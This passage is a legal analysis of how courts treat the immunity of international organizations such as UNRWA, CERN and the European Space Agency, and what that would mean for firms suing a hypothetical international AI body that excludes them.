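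An excluded AI firm would gain more from this argument than an unpaid contractor would. The contractor can often use the commercial activity exception, but the firm's complaint may not fit any exception. If the AI body's designation were invalid, the firm would not need one. The body's archives and staff would also lose the Act's protection, so the firm could demand documents from it. This opportunity might not last, because Congress could make the body eligible for designation by funding American participation in it.

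A further objection to the Board's immunity is that its charter names Trump as chairman for an indefinite term, which can continue after he leaves office, and gives him almost complete control over the Board's membership and decisions. Just Security doubted that the usual reasons for immunity are as strong for an organization that a private individual may control. The IOIA does not expressly make immunity depend on who controls an organization, so this objection is more likely to influence Congress than a court. It would also be relevant to any AI body in which one member or one person made the final decisions.

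### What the next President could take back

Without needing Congress to agree, the President can withdraw particular privileges, attach conditions to them, or revoke the whole designation at any time. The President can revoke it because the organization has abused its privileges "or for any other reason", and the organization then no longer counts as an international organization under the Act.

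An AI body whose immunity depended on designation could therefore lose it after any presidential election. A new President who thought the project had treated American companies unfairly could revoke the immunity on the first day in office, or withdraw it only for claims by those companies. An excluded firm might do better to lobby for such an order than to litigate the commercial activity exception for seven years. The firm would still need a valid claim, since the loss of immunity does not make the exclusion unlawful.

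The revocation's effect on a suit over the body's earlier conduct is less clear. The Supreme Court's decision in *Jam* ties an organization's immunity to current law, which suggests that a court might apply the new order to that conduct. Because of that risk, the body's other members would probably want immunity written into a treaty. The litigation over UNRWA is the best evidence of how much protection a treaty gives when an administration changes its mind.

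### The suit against UNRWA

The UN General Assembly created UNRWA in 1949 to provide schooling, health care and emergency aid to Palestinian refugees. In *Estate of Siman Tov v. UNRWA*, foreign plaintiffs sued the agency and seven current and former officials in federal court in New York over the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 240 captive. They alleged that UNRWA had knowingly let Hamas use its facilities for command centers, tunnels and weapons stores, and that Hamas members on its staff had taken part in the attack. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which allows foreigners to sue over certain violations of international law, and some also relied on a statute about torture.

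UNRWA has no designation under the IOIA. It relied on the UN's 1946 convention, which grants "immunity from every form of legal process". American courts have held that the convention covers the UN's subsidiary organs, which are bodies created by the General Assembly and other main organs. The convention does not cover specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization, which have their own founding treaties. The United States never joined the separate convention for those agencies, so if UNRWA was a specialized agency, it had neither a treaty nor a designation to protect it in an American court.

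The Biden administration told the court in July 2024 that UNRWA was a subsidiary organ with absolute immunity. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the same court the opposite. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *On UNRWA's Immunity*, the Trump administration argued that the General Assembly has only the powers listed in the UN Charter and had no authority to create an agency like UNRWA. It also argued that UNRWA operates like a specialized agency, since it signs its own commercial contracts, has its own staff rules and gets most of its money from voluntary contributions.

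The post, which is openly hostile to the administration, answered the first argument with opinions of the International Court of Justice. The court advised in 1949 that the UN also has the implied powers it needs to perform its duties, and in 1962 it approved the General Assembly's practice of creating subsidiary organs. As for the second argument, other UN relief bodies also sign contracts and rely on voluntary contributions. The UN controls UNRWA in ways it does not control specialized agencies: the Secretary-General appoints UNRWA's head, and the General Assembly periodically renews its mandate and could let it expire.

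Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case on 30 September 2025, ruling that both UNRWA and the officials were immune. She found that the convention "unambiguously grants immunity" to UNRWA as a subsidiary organ, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. General Assembly resolutions had called UNRWA a subsidiary organ, and a UN organization chart from March 2025 listed it as one. Courts ordinarily give significant weight to the government's reasonable reading of a treaty, but they do not have to follow it, and Torres gave little weight to either administration's statement. She also refused to create an exception for violations of the most fundamental rules of international law, because the convention's only exception is an express waiver.

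The ruling left open one argument that could matter to an AI body. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) describes a footnote in which the Justice Department argued that UNRWA was not eligible for designation because Trump had cut off American funding in February 2025. Torres did not need to decide this. If the department is right, a President might be able to make an organization ineligible by ending American participation or funding. That would not necessarily mean that an organization already designated loses its designation, but a plaintiff would argue that it does.

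### The appeal and the newer cases

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Gavriel Mairone, said they would appeal and that UNRWA had no absolute immunity to "aid and abet" atrocities (Associated Press, *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas' deadly attack on Israel*, 2025). The appeal went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. On 29 January 2026, a group that includes three former US attorneys general asked to file a brief supporting the plaintiffs (Mukasey, Meese and colleagues, 2026). Their law firm, Holtzman Vogel, said their argument rested on the convention's wording, the history of its ratification and UNRWA's alleged links to terrorism. No decision has emerged so far, and in April 2026 UNRWA was still relying on Torres's ruling.

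A group of US citizens filed a related suit, *Atzili v. UNRWA*, in the same court in July 2025. According to Inner City Press (2025), their 215-page complaint names the same seven officials and relies on the Anti-Terrorism Act. The court does not appear to have ruled on immunity yet. If the Second Circuit upholds Torres's reading of the convention, the judge in *Atzili* will have to follow it, and the plaintiffs will need to show that the Anti-Terrorism Act overrides the convention.

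In a third suit, *Estate of Sha'arabany v. UNRWA*, filed in Washington in July 2025, the government changed its argument in a statement submitted on 3 April 2026, which UNRWA (2026) answered three weeks later. By UNRWA's account, the government now accepts that the convention is an "absolute shield" for the UN's subsidiary organs, and that they do not need the IOIA as well. But it argues that the General Assembly's functions are "deliberative", so an agency that runs relief programs cannot be one of its subsidiary organs.

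UNRWA answered that the convention contains no such test and the Charter lets the Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it "deems necessary". The test would also threaten the UN's refugee agency (more than 14,000 staff) and its children's fund (more than 17,000). American courts have upheld the immunity of both. In an earlier suit against the UN's development program, the government had argued that a test based on functions would contradict the convention. This record makes its new position hard to defend, but an appeals court in Washington could still disagree with the one in New York.

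An AI body would be safer with a separate treaty that names it and copies the 1946 wording than as a subsidiary organ of the United Nations. On Torres's reasoning, a General Assembly resolution making it a subsidiary organ would be enough to give it absolute immunity in American courts, with no designation and no vote in Congress. But training AI models is very far from deliberation, so a hostile administration could use the argument that the current one is making against UNRWA. Under a separate treaty, a new administration could still change sides in court, but it would have to persuade a judge that the wording was ambiguous, whereas it could revoke a designation on its own.

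The treaty might also provide for a ruling from outside the United States. Under the 1946 convention, a dispute between the UN and a member about the convention's meaning goes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method, and both must accept the court's opinion as decisive. Transnational Litigation Blog argued that the United States should have taken its objection to UNRWA to that court. But American courts interpret treaties for themselves, even where a judgment of the international court binds the United States. Such a clause would therefore put diplomatic pressure on a new administration but would not settle an excluded firm's case.

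### Congress and Exxon's claim against Cuba

A treaty also gives little protection against a new Congress. In American courts, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty where the two directly conflict, although the United States may still be breaking its promise to the other parties. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Exxon's suit over Cuban property suggests that Congress can remove immunity without mentioning it.

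Fidel Castro's government confiscated Exxon's refinery, terminals and more than a hundred service stations in Cuba in 1960. A US claims commission valued the loss at more than $70 million in 1969, but Exxon had no good way to sue for it. In 1996 the Helms-Burton Act gave Americans a right to sue "any person" who traffics in property that Cuba confiscated from them. It defined "person" to include a foreign state's agencies and instrumentalities, such as state-owned companies. Exxon sued the companies that had taken over its business, seeking more than $1 billion, and they claimed immunity under the FSIA.

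In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026), Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that the Helms-Burton Act had removed the Cuban companies' immunity, so Exxon did not need to fit its claim into an FSIA exception. He gave four reasons. Congress had expressly allowed suits against state entities. If plaintiffs had needed an exception, the right to sue would have been nearly useless, because the exceptions that might have applied require a commercial link to the United States, which the American embargo made almost impossible to show. The Act also placed these suits under the courts' general jurisdiction over federal law rather than the FSIA's separate jurisdiction. Finally, it let the President suspend the suits, much as the State Department had effectively decided questions of immunity before 1976.

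Justice Kagan's dissent, which two other justices joined, treated the right to sue and the removal of immunity as separate questions. The Act mentions only the right to sue. An earlier draft also removed immunity, but Congress dropped that clause after the Justice Department objected. Kagan thought the Act made sense without the clause because the Act was aimed mainly at private investors in confiscated property. Kavanaugh replied that the draft had applied to foreign governments themselves, and that Congress did not need "magic words" to remove immunity.

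Brett and Evans (2026), in *Exxon v. CIMEX and the Erosion of Foreign Sovereign Immunity*, expect plaintiffs to argue that other statutes, including the antitrust laws, remove immunity in the same way. They concede that the argument may fail. Kavanaugh's opinion gives it little support, since he wrote that the FSIA still governs suits under general laws and that only a few statutes expressly allow suits against foreign states or their agencies.

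The decision would therefore help an excluded firm more in lobbying Congress than in suing. If Congress disliked the AI body, it could pass a law that lets American developers sue over their exclusion and names international organizations among the possible defendants. That law would prevail over a designation and an earlier treaty. Congress might also pass it years after the exclusion, as it passed the Helms-Burton Act 36 years after Castro's property seizures.

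The President could veto such a law, or might accept it in return for the power to suspend it. Presidents of both parties continuously suspended suits under the Helms-Burton Act until May 2019, and Exxon sued on the day the suspension ended. An AI firm with a similar right might be able to sue only under some administrations.

Winning would not guarantee payment either. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* points out that the Cuban companies' property keeps its separate protection from seizure, and that the exceptions to that protection also require a link to the United States. An AI body with computing clusters in the United States would have much more to lose than Cuba does, but its creditors would still have to show that it used those clusters for commercial activity, unless Congress removed that protection as well.

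### Ending private suits by international agreement

A President who supported the AI body might be able to stop an excluded firm's suit even if a court had found an exception to immunity. The precedent comes from the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. Companies with claims against Iran obtained court orders tying up some of those assets. One was the engineering firm Dames & Moore, which claimed about $3.4 million for studies of a site for a nuclear power plant.

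Carter's government secured the hostages' release in an agreement of 19 January 1981, his last full day in office. The United States promised to end these lawsuits in its own courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, with arbitrators from both countries and from neutral ones. A $1 billion account funded with Iranian assets would pay awards against Iran. Ronald Reagan confirmed Carter's orders in February and suspended the claims that the tribunal could hear. Dames & Moore then sued the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan, arguing that no President had the power to do this.

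In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the settlement. A statute on economic emergencies allowed the President to cancel the orders against Iranian assets and send the assets abroad. No statute specifically allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign countries since the 1790s, and Congress had long accepted the practice. Justice Rehnquist deliberately kept the opinion narrow, relying on the settlement being necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute and stressing that the tribunal could give the companies meaningful relief. The Court left open whether suspending a claim takes the owner's property, but a company that thought so could seek compensation from the United States in a separate court.

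The members of an AI body could likewise agree to send all claims by outside companies to a tribunal, and the President could then try to suspend any suits in American courts. This would be harder to justify than the settlement with Iran, because earlier settlements covered Americans' claims against foreign governments, while the United States would belong to the AI body, and there might be no crisis to resolve. Congress could remove most of the doubt by approving the tribunal when it approved American membership.

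A firm might not be worse off before such a tribunal, since a court could dismiss its case on grounds of immunity. That would depend largely on whether the tribunal had money to pay its awards. Iran's creditors could collect from the $1 billion account, but the claims commission that assessed Exxon's loss in 1969 had no Cuban money to distribute.

Carter's settlement also survived the change of government a day later. To reopen an AI tribunal's cases in American courts, a President would have to break an agreement with every other member of the body, a much larger step than revoking a designation.

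## CERN: immunity in the host states and in American courts

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European Organization for Nuclear Research, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They are usually thinking of CERN's science and shared funding, but its legal position would matter just as much to a firm excluded from the project. CERN has absolute immunity in Switzerland but may have none in the United States, where such a firm would be most likely to sue.

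### The convention and the host agreements

Twelve European states had ratified CERN's founding convention by September 1954 (Pintat, 2015, *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord*, a report to the French Senate). The convention gives CERN legal personality in every member state but leaves immunity to separate agreements with the states that host its laboratories. Under Article XI, disputes between members about the convention go to the International Court of Justice unless the members agree on another method (LawReader, *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*). Neither companies nor the United States, which is not a member, can use that procedure.

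The main host agreement is the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). Five of its articles would matter to a plaintiff:

- Article 3 bars Swiss officials from CERN's land and buildings unless the director general or an authorized representative expressly consents.
- Article 4 makes CERN's archives inviolable, along with every other document it owns or holds.
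- Article 6 gives CERN immunity from every form of legal process, except where its Council or the Council's delegate formally waives it. The article also protects CERN's property from search, confiscation and any other kind of seizure.
- Article 16 gives officials and experts immunity for what they do in their official capacity.
- Article 24 requires CERN to make appropriate arrangements for settling disputes over its contracts, and other disputes on points of private law.

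The director general must waive an official's immunity if it obstructs justice and a waiver would not harm CERN. The agreement imposes no such duty for CERN's own immunity. Article 24 is supposed to make up for that, but it does not name a court or tribunal where an outsider could bring a claim. Article 28 provides a three-member tribunal for disputes about the agreement itself, but only Switzerland and CERN can use it.

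The Swiss agreement is more stable than an American designation, which the President can revoke at any time. Switzerland would first have to try to negotiate changes, and could then withdraw only with two years' notice.

CERN also has a site in France, under a 1965 agreement, revised in 1972. Pintat describes it as a conventional agreement that protects the organization, its facilities, its staff and the members' representatives. France and CERN have settled at least one dispute by bargaining, though an outside company has much less to bargain with. In 2008 CERN bought two buildings in Paris without paying about €1.2 million in registration duties. Under a settlement signed in 2013, CERN agreed to pay, France promised a contribution to cover the cost, and CERN's future purchases of official premises became exempt.

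A 2004 protocol extends CERN's legal protection into other member states that join it. The text, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten van de Europese Organisatie*, makes CERN's archives inviolable wherever they are, but it grants immunity from suit only for official activities. That immunity has exceptions for road accidents involving CERN's vehicles, some counterclaims and the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. The United States has not joined the protocol.

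### The contractors who dug the tunnel

In 1983 CERN hired five European construction companies, the Fougerolle group, to dig a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel for a new particle collider. The work ran into difficulties, and in 1986 the companies began arbitration, as their contract required. They claimed an extra 430 million Swiss francs. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded them about 45 million for the cost of speeding up the work. The companies asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, to annul the award, but they lost (*Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, 1992).

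The judges held that CERN's immunity was absolute. Swiss law distinguishes between the sovereign and commercial acts of foreign states, but the judges refused to apply that distinction to international organizations. They reasoned that an organization's immunity comes from a specific agreement rather than from general international law, and that an organization has no territory of its own. This immunity covered even a dispute over a building contract, which is clearly commercial, so it is much broader than the immunity the US Supreme Court left the IFC in *Jam*.

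The companies also could not treat the arbitration clause as a waiver. CERN's standard contract conditions send disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. If the parties cannot agree on a chair, the president of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal appoints one. The judges concluded that CERN had designed this procedure to keep national courts out, so agreeing to it did not mean accepting the courts' jurisdiction. According to the official report of the judgment, the Swiss Federal Tribunal's *Schiedsgerichtsbarkeit und gerichtliche Immunität einer internationalen Organisation*, the judges also wondered whether they could have heard an appeal by CERN itself, but did not decide.

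American law is more favorable to a company in this position because the FSIA has an exception for arbitration agreements. Still, the Fougerolle group had a remedy despite CERN's immunity, since arbitrators had heard its claim and ordered CERN to pay 45 million francs.

### Claims without a contract

The companies had also claimed the cost of work by their subcontractors. The arbitrators rejected this part of the claim, mainly because CERN had taken care not to contract directly with the subcontractors. The companies then took over the subcontractors' claims and began a second arbitration in 1993.

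According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), the new panel decided in 1997 that it had no jurisdiction because CERN's arbitration clause covered only disputes over its own contracts. Article 24 also requires arrangements for other private-law disputes, but CERN could choose the method for settling those. A majority of the arbitrators added that CERN would violate Article 24 if it flatly refused to settle the dispute.

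CERN refused. The companies asked the Swiss foreign ministry to compel it, and after two years the ministry declined, noting that arbitrators had already considered the dispute twice. The ministry later dismissed a formal request as inadmissible. On appeal in January 2004, the Swiss government held that the ministry should have considered that request on its merits, but then did so itself and rejected it. The government thought the companies could have claimed the subcontractors' bills as their own costs in the original arbitration, and that they could not make up for failing to do so with new legal constructions. The Federal Tribunal ruled against the companies later that year.

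The companies finally complained that Switzerland had denied them access to a court, a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2009, 23 years after the original arbitration began, the European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible. It agreed that the companies had lost their hearing on the subcontractors' claims through poor tactics. It also held that Article 24 is part of a treaty between Switzerland and CERN alone, so private companies cannot rely on it directly.

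That holding would hurt an excluded AI firm, which would have no contract with the AI body either. If the body's headquarters agreement copied Article 24, the host government could demand that the body settle the firm's claim, but the firm could not. The firm would have one advantage over the contractors, because the European court stressed that they had freely accepted CERN's arbitration clause and had been able to put their claims to arbitrators. A firm that had never agreed to anything or had a hearing might get a different answer.

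### Suing France instead of CERN

About three quarters of the tunnel was to run under France, where its determined opponents included a local nature association, several landowners and Lucile Hanouz, a trade union official who helped lead the campaign against it. Since they could not sue CERN, they sued the French state. Drouet, Gassmann and Belina (2021) reconstructed the campaign, largely from Hanouz's papers, in *Contestations autour de la construction de collisionneurs de particules du CERN*.

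At first this worked. In June 1981 the administrative court in Lyon ruled against digging an exploratory tunnel, and work on the site stopped. CERN's new director general met the opponents and began a dialogue with them. In December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the ruling and work resumed. Still, a suit against the host state had delayed an international organization's project for almost six months.

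In May 1983 the French government declared the collider to be of public utility, which allowed it to expropriate the ground the tunnel would pass through. The opponents brought three challenges to this decree in the Conseil d'État. The nature association complained that the studies of the effects on geology and water were inadequate. It also objected to CERN's immunity, arguing that the new ring would put 6,500 hectares and 27,000 residents at least partly beyond the reach of French law. France had originally provided about 250 hectares.

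The ruling came on 25 July 1986 and appears in the law reports as *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990). Bertrand Girod de l'Ain, a journalist and professor, represented the nature association in the campaign. The issues included whether the extension affected CERN's immunity, whether France first had to amend its agreements with CERN, and whether the environmental studies were adequate.

The opponents lost. Drouet and colleagues write that the courts said they lacked jurisdiction to judge whether the procedure was lawful. But this explanation comes from a general history of French anti-nuclear protest, and the range of issues in the law report suggests that the judges may also have examined the substance.

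Lucile Hanouz's sister Evelyne fought the expropriation of the ground beneath her own land. In April 1985 she persuaded France's highest civil court to quash the order, but a new one followed two months later, and the state paid her 9.20 francs.

A firm facing a ban like the one in the MAGIC proposal could likewise sue the national government that imposed it, because a government cannot claim an international organization's immunity. The French cases suggest that such a suit is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. When a court found a fault in the expropriation, the government started the process again, and the collider opened in 1989.

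### The suits over the Large Hadron Collider

CERN later built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel. In March 2008, before it started up, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American physics laboratory Fermilab and CERN.

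The United States had contributed about $531 million to the collider, which cost more than $5 billion. Wagner and Sancho argued that the National Environmental Policy Act therefore required American agencies to produce an environmental impact statement.

Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in September 2008. The American defendants, not CERN, had moved to dismiss. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only to a "major federal action", and Gillmor found the American contribution too small for the collider to qualify, the ABA Journal reported. The United States had paid less than 10% of the cost, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). The collider had already broken down when she ruled, after nine days of operation.

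The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on a different ground. It held that Wagner lacked standing, which requires a genuine injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. He had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). He also could not blame the American government for the collider, because the United States was only an observer at CERN and had no control over it.

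The judges also thought that a ruling for Wagner would change nothing, because CERN owned and ran the collider and was not a party to the case. They noted that CERN had "never been properly served", according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The plaintiffs had named CERN as a defendant but had not delivered the court papers to it in the way the law requires. CERN never had to defend itself, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2010) marked its ruling as non-precedential. The dismissals did not depend on CERN's immunity, so the case is no evidence that CERN is immune in American courts.

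In Europe, a group including the German biochemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the collider's launch. The court refused but had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

### CERN's position in American law

Observer status at CERN does not seem to count as the participation that the IOIA requires. Both houses of Congress have worked on a separate law for CERN, so members have evidently assumed that it needs one. Still, one could argue that Congress authorized participation when it paid for part of the collider.

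The U.S. House of Representatives passed its version of the *PARTNER Act* on 2 September 2025. The bill covers CERN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean Community, with a separate provision for the African Union's mission to the United Nations. It would authorize the President to extend the IOIA to CERN, on terms the President chooses, as if the United States participated in CERN, but it would not give CERN immunity directly.

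The Senate's narrower *PARTNER with ASEAN, CERN, and PIF Act* (2025), which contains the same provision, had come out of committee in June. After the House vote, the House bill still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Any bill that has not passed both houses lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The immediate reason for the CERN provision is the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, a $3 billion physics project in the United States. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing Appropriate Recognition and Treatment Needed to Enhance Relations Act* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said the bill would let CERN send its scientists to work on the experiment in person. Representative Joaquin Castro said the organizations in the bill had lacked the recognition that other international institutions receive.

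Without such a law and a presidential order under it, CERN has no immunity under the IOIA and would need another basis for claiming it. General international law is unlikely to provide one. The Swiss judges in *Fougerolle* held that organizations always derive their immunity from a specific international agreement, and CERN's list of its fundamental texts includes no agreement with the United States. CERN could also argue that it is a joint agency of its member states, which might bring it directly under the FSIA and give it restrictive immunity. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed for an organization with more than twenty members, none of which controls it.

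CERN would still have defences that do not depend on immunity. An American court can hear a case only if the defendant has enough connection with the United States, which is doubtful for most of what CERN does in Geneva. A plaintiff who won would also have to find CERN property outside Switzerland, because Article 6 protects its property in Switzerland from seizure. But these defences become weaker as CERN does more work in the United States, which helps explain why it would want designation now.

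Designation would not give CERN the protection it has in Switzerland. Castro told the House that privileges and immunities protect organizations from lawsuits that could disrupt their work, but since *Jam* the IOIA has given only restrictive immunity, unless another law or treaty adds to it. If CERN hired a company to dig a tunnel in Illinois and then refused to pay, the company could probably sue.

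### How an AI body that excludes its competitors would differ

The *Convention for the establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1953) forbids work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A physicist in a non-member state can read them, and nothing in CERN's purposes stops another country from building its own collider. CERN's opponents in court have been contractors, neighbours and people who feared an accident, and none was a competitor whose business CERN had taken away.

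The AI body in the MAGIC proposal would be almost the opposite of CERN, because it would have a secure facility and a legal monopoly. Publishing its models would give excluded firms much less to complain about, but would also defeat the purpose of securing them. Belfield's partnership, which involves no ban, falls somewhere between CERN and the MAGIC body.

An excluded firm could show an injury more easily than Wagner could. It could produce cancelled chip orders and accounts showing lost sales, whereas he had only a theory about black holes. It could also better answer the argument that the American government was not responsible, because the United States, which had no control over CERN, would lead Belfield's partnership and house its computing clusters. A court order against American agencies could therefore have a real effect on the project. But American membership could also hurt the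 firm's case, because if a treaty or an Act of Congress authorized it, the AI body would be eligible for designation, which CERN was not.

CERN offers its contractors arbitration partly because it agreed to do so in return for immunity, and partly because it needs companies to build its machines. An AI body would also have good reason to offer arbitration to the chip suppliers and builders it needed, but no similar reason to offer it to a competitor it was trying to keep out. Unless the founding governments insisted on a tribunal for outsiders, the competitor could end up like CERN's subcontractors, with a claim that no arbitrator had power to hear.

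Where the firm sued would then matter a great deal. If the AI body had its seat in Geneva under an agreement like CERN's, a Swiss court would probably dismiss the suit at the outset, even if the body sold its models around the world. Under *Fougerolle*, it is irrelevant whether an organization's activities are commercial. In a California court, those sales could be the firm's best argument against immunity.

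## The European Space Agency: claims by suppliers and workers

The European Space Agency (ESA), which European governments created by a 1975 treaty, resembles an AI laboratory more than a development bank does, because it does technical work, buys software and brings in outside programmers. A software supplier that sued ESA in New Jersey overcame its immunity, but two programmers who sued it in Germany did not.

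ESA's immunity comes from an annex to the treaty. With small exceptions, such as for road accidents and for enforcing arbitration awards, nobody can sue the agency unless its Council, where the member states sit, expressly waives immunity in the particular case. ESA's Council, unlike CERN's, has a duty to waive immunity where it "would impede the course of justice" and a waiver would not prejudice the agency's interests. In the United States, ESA is also designated under the IOIA, a status dating from President Johnson's designation of its predecessor in 1966.

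### The software licences

OSS Nokalva, a New Jersey company, sold ESA tools for developing the agency's own software. They signed four licences between 1996 and 2004, each forbidding ESA to transfer the software without the company's written consent. In May 2008 the company sued, alleging that ESA had distributed the software to third parties, including potential OSS customers, and had not paid for all of it. Besides breach of contract, it claimed several torts (civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract), including unlawful interference with its customer relationships.

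In the 1996 licence, a clause accepting New Jersey's courts was crossed out, and disputes were to go to arbitration in Princeton. In the other three licences, ESA "expressly submits" to the courts of New Jersey. The IOIA allows waivers by contract, so these clauses might have been enough to waive ESA's immunity. ESA replied that it had left them in by mistake, and that only its Council, not the employees who signed, had the authority to waive immunity.

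Judge Mary Cooper of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey avoided this question in *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency*, decided in August 2009, though she remarked that ESA's employees had knowingly negotiated such terms for eight years. She followed the D.C. Circuit's *Atkinson* ruling and held that ESA had absolute immunity, but found a waiver in ESA's own treaty. She combined the Council's duty to waive immunity with the D.C. Circuit's corresponding-benefit test, reasoning that ESA needs suppliers to trust it, so letting them sue would serve its interests rather than prejudice them. She extended the waiver to the tort claims because they arose from the same licences.

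This argument has a weakness. Even if ESA had a duty to waive its immunity, the treaty leaves that decision to the Council, which had not made one. The Third Circuit noticed this gap in *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010) and let the suit proceed for a different reason. Judge Sloviter held that ESA had never had absolute immunity, because immunity under the IOIA changes with the law on foreign governments. The US Supreme Court adopted the same reading nine years later in *Jam*.

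ESA had made this easier by conceding at the hearing that Germany could be sued if it had bought the same licences. Like Judge Pillard later in *Jam*, Sloviter saw no good reason for states to gain protection by acting together, and she thought it might tempt them to do so to escape their obligations. She also pointed out that, of the 80 organizations then on the list, presidents had designated 39 after 1976, when foreign states already had only restrictive immunity. It would be strange if Congress had meant those 39 to have the immunity that foreign states had in 1945.

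Nobody disputed that the licences were commercial activity, which made the rest simple. ESA had bought a product from an American company under contracts governed by New Jersey law, and the company complained about what ESA did with it. The Indian villagers in *Jam* had no direct dealings with the IFC.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether the contracts themselves waived ESA's immunity. A company selling chips to an AI body would therefore be wise to have the body's governing council approve any waiver, rather than rely on a purchasing officer's signature. Since *Jam*, a supplier in the United States can often sue without a waiver. A waiver matters more if the deal has little connection with the United States, or if the supplier expects to sue in a country that gives international organizations absolute immunity, such as Switzerland.

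### The programmers in Darmstadt

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British systems programmers, began working at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. ESA never hired them directly. A British company and later an Irish one supplied them, and from 1982 they worked through companies of their own. In October 1990 the Irish company told them that the arrangement would finish at the end of the year. They sued ESA in the local labour court, claiming to be ESA staff under a German law on temporary workers. That law treats a worker as an employee of the business where he works if an agency hires him out without the required permit.

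ESA invoked its immunity, and the labour courts dismissed the case at all three levels. The two programmers also asked the Council for a waiver, which it refused in December 1992. The Council's duty to waive immunity, on which Judge Cooper later relied in New Jersey, had therefore not helped them.

They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees for disputes over "civil rights and obligations". They had to bring the complaint against Germany because ESA is not a party to the convention. The court's judgment in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) is still the leading European decision on whether immunity is compatible with that right.

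The court accepted that a state may limit access to its courts if the limit leaves the essence of the right intact, has a legitimate aim, and is proportionate to that aim. Immunity has a legitimate aim because it protects organizations from interference by individual governments. Whether it is proportionate depends on the circumstances, and a "material factor" is whether the plaintiff had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting his rights. The judges added that states cannot escape their human rights obligations by handing a task to an organization.

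Waite and Kennedy lost partly because the judges thought the men had two alternatives to suing ESA in German courts. The men claimed to be ESA staff, so they should have let the agency's independent Appeals Board, which handles staff disputes, decide whether they were. They could also have sought damages from the companies that had hired them out. In addition, the judges did not want to make an international organization defend itself in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law. The judgment was unanimous, although the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the court did, had sided with Germany by only 17 votes to 15.

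This was a lenient application of the test. The Board might have ruled that the men were not staff and refused to hear their claims, and a suit against the agencies could have won them money but not a job at ESA. Evidently, an alternative can be "reasonable" even if the plaintiff might not get a hearing or cannot obtain the remedy he wants.

### Srebrenica: immunity without any alternative

The court did not say what should happen if a plaintiff has no alternative. That question came up when relatives of victims of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre sued the United Nations and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. The UN Security Council had declared the town a safe area, but a battalion of Dutch peacekeepers failed to protect it. The Dutch courts held that the UN had absolute immunity.

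In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN under Dutch or UN law, but found their complaint inadmissible. It held that the lack of an alternative did not by itself violate the right to a court, and that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide one. The court gave great weight to the fact that the peacekeepers' mandate came from the Security Council's powers over peace and security. It reasoned that if national courts could judge such operations, individual states could interfere with the UN's most important task. The relatives' claim against the Netherlands was also still pending.

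Papa, a professor of international law in Rome, argued that the court should have interpreted the UN's immunity in light of human rights law, and could then have made an alternative procedure a condition of immunity. The view that organizations never need to provide an alternative goes too far. Henquet (2022), in *The third-party liability of international organisations*, identified nine Strasbourg cases on the immunity of international organizations. The court found no violation in any of them, but Srebrenica was the only one in which the plaintiffs had no alternative. That case also involved Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. An AI body that governments set up by their own treaty could not rely on Article 103 and would not automatically have a Security Council mandate.

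### The fuel supplier and NATO

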